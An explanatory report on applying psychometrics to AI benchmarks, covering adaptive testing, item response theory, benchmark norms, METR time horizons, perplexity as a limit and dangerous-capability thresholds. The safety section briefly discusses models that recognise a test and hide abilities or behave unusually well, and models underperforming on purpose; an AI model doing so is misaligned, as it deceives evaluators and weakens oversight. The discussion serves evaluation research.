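Suppose abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and every question has a discrimination of 2. The first question has a difficulty of 0. A right answer raises the estimate of the test-taker's ability to 0.52, so the computer chooses a question with a difficulty of about 0.5. A wrong answer to that one lowers the estimate to 0.16, and the next question has about that difficulty.

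Each well-matched question in this example adds one unit of information, so 12 of them reduce the standard error to 0.3. If every question were three units too easy for the taker, the same precision would require more than 1,100 questions.

### Why the best questions wear out first

Everyone starts with the same ability estimate, so without some randomness everyone gets the same first question. After that, the formula favours questions with high discrimination. For anyone within about 1.3 units of the average, a question of average difficulty with a discrimination of 2 provides more information than a perfectly matched question with a discrimination of 1. If ability follows a bell curve, 81% of takers fall within that range. An adaptive test therefore uses a few highly discriminating questions constantly and leaves much of the bank unused.

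The Sympson-Hetter method, named for two researchers who published it in 1985, limits this overuse. *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2024) describes it as a probability filter between selecting a question and giving it. For a question that the computer would otherwise select too often,

chance of giving it once selected = target exposure / chance of selecting it

If the computer selects a question for 60% of takers and the target is 20%, it gives the question one time in three. The other two times, it moves on to the next most informative question. That question then comes up more often and may also need a lower probability of being given, so test makers run repeated simulations to find probabilities that keep every question within the target.

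Limits on item reuse can be approximate. *S2A3* (2026), which describes a method for high-stakes adaptive tests, simulated 100,000 sessions with a target exposure rate of 1%. The most exposed questions appeared in 1.09% to 1.24% of sessions.

A cap also requires a large bank of questions. If each test has 30 questions and no more than 20% of test takers may see any one of them, the bank needs at least 30/0.2, or 150, questions. With a 1% cap, it needs at least 3,000. These minimums are enough only if the test uses all questions equally, and according to the survey, the Sympson-Hetter method may do little to increase the use of questions that the computer rarely selects.

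### The case for adaptive AI benchmarks

Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that AI evaluation should move from fixed tests to adaptive ones, as human testing did. Two of them work at ETS, which ran the adaptive GRE. *Position* compares today's benchmarks to paper-and-pencil exams, which were long because they had to include questions for every level of ability. Running one model on all of HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, takes over 4,000 hours on graphics processors, or $10,000 in fees.

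They think evaluators should estimate a model's underlying ability instead of counting its right answers. If a model solves a question with a difficulty of 0.6 and fails one with a difficulty of 0.8, its ability probably lies in between, and much harder questions would add little information. They expect this to work for AI because models share similar designs and training methods, which makes their performance predictable. They also argue that adaptive testing protects a benchmark, because each model answers a different subset of the questions.

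Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that more research is needed to determine whether psychometric principles fully apply to AI or whether the field needs its own "Machine Psychometrics."

### What adaptive selection gained

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) tested six models adaptively during training. Developers regularly save copies of a model in training, called checkpoints, and test them to see whether the model is improving. The researchers used the results of 102 other models to estimate the properties of the questions in six benchmarks, then chose questions adaptively for each checkpoint.

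Scores became much steadier. With 100 questions per benchmark, a measure of the random movement between checkpoints fell from 19.8 for randomly chosen questions to 6.1. Scoring random questions with the item response model only reduced it to 17.8, so most of the improvement came from the adaptive selection.

Results on one benchmark also better predicted a model's rank on another benchmark that tests the same ability. With 10 questions, the average error fell from 20 places to about 10, and better scoring accounted for more than half of the improvement. With 500 questions, the error fell only from 9.1 places to 8.3. On MMLU, the adaptive method beat random selection on both measures with one-fiftieth as many questions.

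Adaptive selection also largely avoided faulty questions. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set. A question with a wrong answer key usually has low discrimination, so the algorithm rarely selects it.

The evidence on saturation comes partly from HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models pick the most plausible continuation of a short description. During the last 30% of one model's training, its percentage score on HellaSwag stopped rising, while its estimated ability kept improving steadily. The model had only 7 billion parameters, so the benchmark presumably still contained questions that were hard for it.

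ATLAS, an adaptive method for finished models, relies on far more data. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) estimated the properties of questions in five benchmarks from the answers of more than 3,000 models per benchmark. At its strictest setting, ATLAS gives a model at least 30 questions and stops once the standard error is 0.1 or less, or after 500 questions. It needed an average of 41 to 89 questions, depending on the benchmark. On HellaSwag, 41 questions chosen by ATLAS from 5,600 gave an average error of 0.157 in estimated ability, compared with 0.240 for 100 random questions.

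ATLAS does less well at estimating the ordinary percentage score. On GSM8K, its average error was 3.9 percentage points with 70 questions, compared with 2.6 points for 100 random questions. ATLAS also seems to understate its error. A standard error of 0.1 implies an average error of about 0.08, but the actual average was about 0.15 on GSM8K and on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Some models may have reached the 500-question limit before ATLAS reached its target precision, which could explain part of the difference.

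An ability estimate can separate models with the same percentage score. Two models each scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, but their estimated abilities were 1.2 and 0.6 because the first did better on hard questions and worse on easy ones. This could be a real difference, but a model that had seen some of the hard questions in training could produce the same pattern. Zhuang and colleagues recommend treating the pattern as a possible sign of contamination.

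Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues tested adaptive question selection on eight safety benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026). On three of them, using about ten adaptively chosen questions cut the cost by 97% to 99%. Much of that saving came from asking fewer questions, but the adaptive selection also gave estimates of the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random questions did. With 50 questions, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks, so an evaluator who can run 50 questions may not need an adaptive test.

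### A short test chosen by a neural network

Item response theory can also help designers choose a fixed short test. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents PSN-IRT, a neural network that estimates each model's ability and four properties of each question: difficulty, discrimination, the chance of a lucky guess and the highest success rate that very able models can reach. The researchers applied it to the answers of 12 models on 11 benchmarks with 41,871 questions in total.

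PSN-IRT predicted with 80% accuracy whether a model would answer a question correctly, compared with at most 72% for traditional ways of fitting the same formula. The smaller benchmarks the researchers built with it ranked models more in line with human preferences. The researchers also report perfect agreement between rankings from two halves of the test questions, compared with 0.97 for most traditional methods. But 12 models form only 66 pairs, so 0.97 means the two rankings ordered just one pair differently.

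PSN-IRT can show how close a benchmark is to saturation, but it doesn't make the benchmark more resistant to it. Even in the more challenging benchmarks, many questions were only moderately difficult for the best models. Some had a difficulty of 1.0, while the best models had abilities above 3.0. If such a question has a discrimination of 1, those models have at least an 88% chance of answering it correctly.

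### Many questions and few takers

All these methods depend on good estimates of the questions' properties. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested such estimates on simulated data, where the true abilities and difficulties are known. They based the simulations on six real benchmarks and compared four estimation tools under 18,000 conditions.

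Classical tools sometimes couldn't handle large benchmarks. The faster tools could, but their estimates of question properties and their rankings of models could be unreliable when there were few models or when abilities didn't follow a bell curve. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found similar problems in its simulations. One widely used program failed on tests with 2,000 or 5,000 questions. Adding more models improved the estimates of question properties.

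Psychometricians developed these tools for tests with many takers and relatively few questions, so each question has plenty of answers. AI benchmarks usually test few models on many questions. In Zhou and colleagues' data, PSN-IRT estimates four properties of each question from 12 answers. The researchers deliberately combined eight strong models with four weaker ones, which makes two clusters instead of a bell curve. One of the tools Jiang and colleagues tested was a neural estimator of the same type as PSN-IRT.

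Zhou and colleagues checked their estimates by retraining PSN-IRT on random subsets of the questions, and the new estimates correlated with the originals at 0.74 to 0.95. But the same 12 models answered the questions each time, so the check can't show whether 12 other models would have produced similar estimates.

Adaptive selection makes such errors worse because it favors questions with high estimated discrimination, and some of those estimates are high only because of chance patterns in a small sample. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this by splitting their models into two halves. They picked the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in one half and estimated their discrimination again in the other. On AdvBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, the questions kept only 28% of their original discrimination. Because information depends on the square of discrimination,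 a well-matched question would then provide about 8% of the information that the first estimate implied.

The researchers reduced the problem by adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values. The questions then kept 68% of their discrimination, which left about 46% of the expected information. An adaptive test based on such estimates would still stop too early.

The number of models can also be misleading, because many are variants of one another. Of the 192 models in that study, 36 belonged to Alibaba's Qwen family. If n related takers' answers to a question correlate at r, they provide about as much information about its difficulty as

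n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent takers. With a correlation of 0.5, which is only an illustration, 36 relatives count as about two. People who take the same test can also resemble one another, for example if they went to the same school, but nobody makes dozens of slightly altered copies of one student.

ATLAS shows that a large sample can overcome much of this. Li and colleagues left all 321 models of the Mixtral family out of the estimation for ARC, a benchmark of science questions, and then tested ATLAS on them. The average error was 0.091, compared with 0.084 for a random selection of models. The age of the estimates was a bigger problem. When they based the estimates only on models released before May 2024 and tested ATLAS on later ones, the error rose to 0.126. An adaptive benchmark therefore needs regular updates, much as an IQ test needs new norms.

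### No help above the ceiling

An adaptive test gives a strong model the hardest questions right away, so it can remain useful after overall percentage scores have stopped rising. But it can't add questions harder than those in the bank. On a saturated benchmark such as FrontierMath Tier 4, no way of choosing problems would show how much better the next model is.

The scale becomes unreliable even before a model solves every question. Hofmann and colleagues point out that every question that none of the original models solved gets the same maximum difficulty, though some may be just beyond those models and others far harder. A new, stronger model will quickly reach these questions, and the computer will then have no basis for choosing the next one. The researchers therefore recommend regularly re-estimating question difficulty with results from newer models.

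### Limiting reuse when developers keep copies

ATLAS has no Sympson-Hetter cap. After the first question, it chooses at random from the five most informative ones. Li and colleagues report average exposure rates below 12% on all five benchmarks and argue that low exposure reduces the risk of memorisation. But a low average doesn't rule out heavy use of particular questions. Every model gets the same first question, because ATLAS always starts with the one whose difficulty is closest to zero.

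The share of questions that two models both receive is a better guide to reuse. If ATLAS used all questions equally, this share would be the test length divided by the bank size.

| Benchmark | Questions in the bank | Average test length | Shared questions if use were even | Shared questions in ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 41 | 0.7% | 11.3% |
| GSM8K | 1,307 | 70 | 5.4% | 21.3% |
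| WinoGrande | 1,046 | 70 | 6.7% | 18.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 628 | 48 | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| ARC | 842 | 89 | 10.6% | 19.2% |

On HellaSwag, two models share about 15 times as many questions as they would if ATLAS used every question equally often. The reported average exposure is 3.9%, although a 41-question test drawn from a bank of 5,600 should give an average of only 0.7%. Li and colleagues seem to have averaged over only the questions that ATLAS used at least once. If so, it used about 1,060 questions and left more than 80% of the bank unused.

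Precision and low exposure are hard to combine in a small question bank. For MMLU's 77 college chemistry questions, the strictest setting gave every question to every model. The loosest setting used about 18 questions per model and cut exposure to 23%, but the average error was four times as large.

Even a strict cap may offer little protection, because it depends on each taker seeing only a few questions and forgetting many of them, whereas a developer can keep every question its models receive. Suppose a cap limits a question to 20% of models, and one developer submits ten models. If the computer chooses independently each time, the developer has an 89% chance of receiving the question at least once. If the developer submits 60 checkpoints under a 1% cap, the chance is still 45%. The developer may collect most of the benchmark even though, as Zhuang and colleagues point out, each model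 sees only part of it.

For closed models, a cap should therefore count developers instead of models. The safest version would never send the same question to one developer twice. A bank of 5,600 questions could then supply each developer with about 136 tests of 41 questions, though the later tests would be less precise because the best questions would be used first. Open-weight models that run on the evaluator's own computers need no cap.

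Before adaptive testing can begin, evaluators also have to expose the questions to many models and use their answers to estimate each question's difficulty. They could keep the bank secret by using only open-weight models. But every question that no open model can solve would then get the same difficulty estimate, and those are the questions needed to compare the strongest closed models.

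## Whom to compare an AI model with

An adaptive test places a model on a scale that evaluators built from other models' answers, so even the ability estimate compares the model with those others. The main theoretical objection to giving benchmarks norms is that these other models, unlike the people sampled to norm an IQ test, don't represent a defined and slowly changing population.

Suppose a model scores 70% on a benchmark and beats 90 of the 100 models that evaluators have tested. Over the next year, developers release another 125 models, all of which score higher. The first model still gives the same answers, but it now beats only 90 of 225 models, so it has fallen from the 90th percentile to the 40th. If average human performance on IQ tests rises by three points a decade, the same test performance by a person would take about 77 years to fall that far.

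Frequent re-norming could keep up with the speed, but somebody would still have to decide which models count. That decision can change the model's percentile even when the model and its best rivals stay the same. If the leaderboard removes the 60 weakest models because companies have retired them, the model being ranked beats 30 of 165 and drops to the 18th percentile. If a developer then uploads 100 slightly altered copies of a weak model, the model being ranked beats 130 of 265 and climbs to the 49th.

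In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) doubts that AI models form a population from which anyone can draw conclusions. Training costs keep the number of leading models small. Nobody knows whether two models with the same design and data would turn out alike, or how to count fine-tuned versions. Larger models also arrive before researchers have seen many of the previous size. Estimates of item difficulty based on such a small, changing group may change too often to be useful.

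ATLAS has now drawn on thousands of models, so the argument about numbers is weaker than it was in 2024. But even its estimates went out of date, so the argument about turnover still holds.

*Large Language Model Psychometrics* likewise finds that the right reference population for models "remains undefined". Researchers report raw scores without context, apply human norms, or compare whichever models they happen to have. It is also unclear what counts as one member of the population, because a model's profile can change dramatically with the prompt. Some researchers treat a model as a single test-taker, and others treat it as a population of all the characters it can play.

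Burden wants evaluators to switch to criterion-referenced tests, which compare a system with a fixed standard. For a system that solves mazes, they could report the largest maze it reliably solves instead of the percentage it solves. Adding 100 easy mazes to the test would raise the percentage but not the maximum size, and the size would also help predict how the system will do on a new maze. But evaluators need to know what makes a maze hard, which might be the number of dead ends rather than the size. Nobody has a comparably simple theory of difficulty for mathematical reasoning or good judgement.

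### When a ranking is enough

A company choosing among five current models doesn't need that theory, because it can run all five on tasks like its own and pick the best. It doesn't need a sample either, since those five are the whole population it cares about. How many older models they beat doesn't affect the choice. Burden accepts that benchmarks are useful for comparing models and following the state of the art.

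The company can't learn from a ranking whether any of the five models is good enough. If the work is processing invoices and the best model gets 90% of them right, the company may be better off buying none. It needs a criterion, such as 99% correct, to make that decision. Safety thresholds also have to be based on a criterion, because a model doesn't become less dangerous when its rivals improve.

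### Borrowing people as the comparison group

People are an obvious alternative reference population, because there are billions of them and they change slowly. But Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, warns that human norms may be poor at describing differences between AI models. A rise from 50 to 55 looks small on a scale based on the spread of human scores, but it could be a major improvement for a model. Separate AI norms would avoid this problem, but then an IQ of 130 would mean different things for a person and a model.

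A more basic problem is that a test may not measure the same ability in a model as in a person. Burden's example is Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which people choose the missing piece of a grid of symbols. People who do well on it also tend to be good at solving unfamiliar problems. Since the 1990s, programs written specially for these puzzles have beaten most people at them, but the programmers encoded many of the features by hand. Such a program could get a perfect score without being able to do anything else useful.

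Davis (2018) explains in *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research* that a test can mislead because its writers leave out what every pupil knows, such as the fact that a watermelon won't fit into a sandwich bag. Davis found that only eight of 75 questions in a sample physics test required knowledge of the real world, mostly in minor ways. Examiners can assume that people have this knowledge, but not that machines do. Today's language models can easily answer a question about watermelons, but they may have other gaps that no examiner would think to test.

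Questionnaires written for people have a similar problem. According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics*, several studies found that personality traits and values often don't group together in models the way they do in people.

Researchers can still compare models with people, but they have to check whether the things people find hard are also hard for models. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* cites evidence that they often are, provided there is a good measure of difficulty. On simple tasks such as addition and anagrams, models' success rates fall along an S-shaped curve as difficulty rises.

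### Scales based on how few people succeed

In the same paper, researchers tried to build scales on which each level represents how few people in the world could do a task. They started with text-only questions that people had already answered. The questions came from the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, the public reasoning test ICAR, a two-minute reasoning test in the UK Biobank health study, and ReliabilityBench, a benchmark for language models that includes human results. A language model then rated each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 kinds of demand, using published rubrics.

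The researchers also needed to know what share of the world's population could answer each question. Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so they used a language model to estimate that share. The prompt contained the question, its answer, the test-takers' success rate, and descriptions of the test-takers and the world population. The model had to allow for differences in age, schooling and language, and for how much people forget after leaving school.

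The last step turns the estimated share, p, into a level:

level = −log_B(p)

If the base B is 10, a question that 10% of people can answer is at level 1, and one that 1% can answer is at level 2. With each further level, the share of people who can answer falls by a factor of ten.

The original rubrics assumed a base of about 10 for every kind of demand, but the best-fitting base was about 32 for volume (roughly, how much material a task involves), 5.1 for knowledge and close to 1 for comprehension. At level 3, about one person in 33,000 would succeed at a task whose main demand is volume, compared with one in 133 if the main demand is knowledge. Anyone comparing a model's levels on different abilities therefore has to correct for the base first. A base close to 1 means that people do about equally well at every level, so the comprehension rubric hardly tracks what people find difficult,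 at least on these questions.

To check the extrapolation, the researchers gave language models the results of one subgroup, such as younger people, and asked them to predict the results of everyone who took the test. On ICAR, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for using the subgroup's own success rate. On TIMSS, which covers many countries, the error was 12 to 16 points. The TIMSS predictions correlated with the true results at about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' own results, so the language models seem to have made the ranking of questions worse.

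TIMSS is probably the better guide to how well the method works for the whole world, because estimating results for the whole world also requires extrapolating across countries and school systems. The paper reports that errors grew with cultural distance.

The hardest levels of the scale, which evaluators need for the best models, are especially uncertain. At level 5 with a base of 10, one person in 100,000 succeeds, so a sample of 5,000 would probably contain nobody who does.

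These scales can also drift. Some of the human results date from 2003, and today's pupils might do better or worse. A newer language model might estimate the world population's success rates differently, which would change the levels without any new human test results.

### Measuring tasks in human working time

METR's time horizon uses a simpler human measure. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates how long a human expert would take to complete each task. It then fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results. The time horizon is the human working time at which that curve crosses 50%, however long the model itself takes. If the curve has a slope of 1 on a logarithmic scale, then

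odds of success = time horizon / human working time

A model with a four-hour horizon has 4 to 1 odds, or an 80% chance, of completing a task that takes a person one hour. For an eight-hour task, the odds are 1 to 2, or 33%. This is close to item response theory, except that a task's difficulty comes from people's working time instead of other models' answers. Releasing new models therefore doesn't change an old model's horizon.

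Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the horizon at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with five hours for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier. From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled a little less than twice a year.

But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the model could do nearly all the tasks, so there were few failures to show where its limit was. In January, METR (2026) had enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks, 31 of which would take people at least eight hours. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

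Even the measured times depend on how METR treats people who fail. METR averages only the successful attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failures would raise models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than the horizons themselves. But the analysis couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the trend too.

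An extra hour of human work also doesn't always make a task harder for a model by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. Tasks that take humans about 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A constant doubling time doesn't necessarily mean that AI ability is improving at a constant rate.

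The choice of tasks matters too. In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

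A 12-hour horizon on programming tasks therefore doesn't mean that a model can do 12 hours of any kind of work. If METR combined both kinds of task in one figure, the horizon could fall even though the models had improved, as happened with the Artificial Analysis index.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a yardstick that needs no human test-takers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's argument that AI developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training, before any later training. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then

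loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A lower perplexity means better predictions. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI measures perplexity on internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7, so on average it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. Models began to solve open mathematics problems once the loss had fallen to about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1.

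Measuring a model by its loss when predicting the next token avoids several problems of ordinary benchmarks. The next token is always known, so there is no answer key to go out of date, and the score doesn't depend on which other models exist. Pachocki suggested that companies set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

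Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. One is that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards successful outputs. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of Kaplan's figures, which compare loss with Anthropic's own index of capability.

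| Model | Loss after pre-training | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

On loss alone, GPT-4.5 looks the most capable and the other three look about equal. On the index, o3 is 12 points ahead of GPT-4.5 and 22 ahead of GPT-4o.

Kaplan also objects that a developer can change its loss figure by adjusting the training or the format of the evaluation. A limit on loss would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Because each company measures loss on its own code, only the trends are comparable between companies, not the figures.

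Anthropic competes with OpenAI and used its own index, but data on open-weight models support the point about later training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If this held for closed models, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would transfer so directly, especially if a limit left later training as one of the few ways to improve.

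A perplexity limit would therefore also drift. A figure that companies agreed on in 2026 would allow a more capable model in 2027 and a still more capable one in 2028. To keep the limit equally strict, they would have to lower the permitted capability of the base model each year, using some other measure to decide by how much. Kaplan proposes tracking several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

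The test text can also become outdated. If OpenAI always uses the same code, that code will become less typical of what programmers write. If it switches to newer code, the loss may change because the new code is easier or harder to predict. Running some older models on both sets would show how much of the change comes from the text, much as NAEP's parallel run did in 2004.

### Tools and spending

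A model's result on a task also depends on its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools, check its work and try again, and on how much evaluators spend per attempt. Under the formula above, a model with a four-hour horizon has about a 13% chance of completing a 27-hour task. If it gets five independent attempts, and a program reliably picks out a correct one, its chance rises to 50%, which raises its horizon from 4 hours to 27 without any change to the model. Real attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, so the gain would usually be smaller.

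To measure progress in models, evaluators therefore need to keep the scaffolding and budget the same, or rerun older models whenever either changes. METR changed both its evaluation software and its tasks in January 2026, and found that the software accounted for only a small part of the difference in results.

How long a task takes people also depends on their tools. A programmer with a good AI assistant may finish in two hours what used to take eight. If METR timed new tasks with such programmers and kept the old times for the rest, the new tasks would have shorter times than equally difficult old ones, and models' horizons would appear shorter. Times from different years are comparable only if people worked under the same conditions.

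Perplexity has the opposite weakness. Scaffolding and spending per task can't distort it, because the model only predicts text. But a model's perplexity also wouldn't change if a company found a way to make that model complete tasks ten times as long.

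## Safety tests, cut-offs and models that recognise a test

Developers who want to set a safety limit need to test both a model's dangerous abilities and its conduct. Ability tests check whether the model can cause serious harm, for example by helping a beginner make a known weapon. Conduct tests check whether it will, for example by complying with a request for such help.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) analyses six safety benchmarks, which don't all measure the same thing. On HarmBench, a response counts as safe if the model doesn't go along with a harmful request. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, a response counts as safe if it is wrong. A model that lost most of its biology knowledge would therefore look safer on WMDP without behaving any better.

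If a model has trained on leaked questions from a test of dangerous abilities, it looks more dangerous than it is, and the developer may add safeguards that the model doesn't need. Training on leaked prompts from a conduct test has the opposite effect, making the model look better behaved than it is. A model that recognises a test can give false reassurance on both kinds, by hiding an ability or by behaving unusually well.

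### Danger tests that every new model passes

An easy test for a dangerous capability is useful as long as models fail it. A model that can't solve simple hacking exercises almost certainly can't break into a well-defended network. But a high score doesn't show that a model can, because real attacks are harder than the exercises. Once every new model gets a high score, the test no longer helps to rule out the danger or confirm it.

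This happened to Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from hacking competitions, of which Anthropic used 35. *Section 3*, an unofficial summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's system card (testing report) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives success rates of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100% for the next two models. Anthropic decided that Cybench now gave too little information about the best models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports four other hacking tests instead.

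The same card describes a test of how well the model could run an influence campaign. A version without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both criticisms are fair, but they leave open whether the model crossed the threshold, even though its score suggested that it had. A more cautious rule would treat the threshold as crossed until a better test showed otherwise.

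When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it also lost a test of dangerous capabilities, because the benchmark had helped determine the autonomy level in its risk framework. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still includes fixed question sets in its chapter on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but lists them as additional evaluations. The chapter also covers external testing and the possibility that the model underperformed on purpose.

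Anthropic now also relies on exercises with human experts. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which teams of experts used on difficult research tasks. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in another 14 of 16, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

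An open-ended exercise is harder to saturate than a set of questions with known answers. But it is small and expensive, and these results depend on people's opinions about what they could have done without the model. A second group of experts working without the model would provide better evidence.

*Section 2* of the unofficial summary reports that Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026 to rely less on thresholds that rule a capability in or out and more on overall assessments of risk. This makes sense if no single test is decisive, but it makes Anthropic's decisions harder for outsiders to check. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed the company's second biology threshold, but objects that nobody knows what result would have crossed it.

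### Why a danger threshold must not follow the average

Anthropic defines its biology thresholds by what a model enables people to do. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts an attacker would need to develop a new one. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

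Unlike an IQ cut-off of 70, these definitions don't depend on how others perform, but re-norming would make them do so. Suppose models average 50 points on a test of dangerous capabilities, with a standard deviation of 10, and a developer requires extra safeguards from 65 points, or 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Two years later the average is 80 and the standard deviation is still 10. If the developer re-norms the test and keeps the cut-off at 1.5 standard deviations, extra safeguards start at 95 points. A new model that scores 85 then doesn't need them, although a less capable model that scored 65 did two years earlier.

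A threshold can also drift while its wording stays the same. Whether a model "meaningfully helps" depends on what people could do without it. If evaluators let the comparison group use last year's model, they measure only the latest improvement. Suppose five models in a row each cut the time a dangerous project takes by 20% compared with the one before. Together they cut the time by two thirds, though no single step looks dramatic. Mowshowitz worries about such a series of modest gains and doubts that Anthropic's method would catch the decisive one in advance. Evaluators can avoid this drift by always comparing new models with the same baseline, such as people working without AI.

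The strongest argument for considering other models is that the harm a release adds depends on what is already available. If an equally capable open-weight model is public, withholding another one prevents less harm. Better defences can also make the same hacking ability less dangerous. These are reasons for a developer to reconsider which safeguards a given ability requires and to explain the change openly, but they don't justify tying the threshold automatically to the average model.

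Developers change their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to its thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. After such a change, a developer could judge its current models by both the old and the new definition, much as the College Board published tables for converting old SAT scores. Readers could then see whether the two sides in a dispute disagree about the model or about the definition, as in the case of Mythos 5.2, where Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have triggered its threshold for AI research.

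### What eight conduct benchmarks have in common

Psychometric methods can show whether several tests of conduct measure the same thing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also checked this with their 192 models and eight safety benchmarks, which contain 5,255 questions. They estimated each model's ability separately on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the estimates.

One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers chose three, although one of their checks supported only two. They named the factors after the benchmarks in each group.

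| Factor | Benchmarks | How the researchers scored responses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | language models as judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | a text-similarity model and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | matching set phrases |

OR-Bench-Hard rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. It is in the same group as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, but its scores correlated with theirs at about −0.7. A model can therefore improve on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench just by refusing more often, but it will tend to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard. An average of all eight benchmarks would hide this trade-off and count refusal several times. Truthfulness was practically uncorrelated with refusal strictness (0.01).

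The names of the other two factors are less convincing, because the groups also match the scoring methods exactly. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer both test whether models refuse harmful requests, so we would expect them to group with HarmBench. Instead, AdvBench is grouped with the only other benchmark scored by matching phrases. Some models may word their refusals in ways the phrase list misses, which would lower their scores on both. The researchers could check this by rescoring all the saved responses with a single judge.

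They also built a fixed 25-question test for each factor, using 75 questions in all, about 1.5% of the total. The short tests ranked new models much as the full benchmarks did, with correlations of 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm. Random sets of 25 questions reached 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87, so careful selection helped a lot only with truthfulness. The tests can be this short mainly because the full benchmarks are highly repetitive.

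A short test is useful for checking a model every few days during training. But it can't be more valid than the benchmark it replaces, and a developer could train on 75 published questions much more easily than on 5,000.

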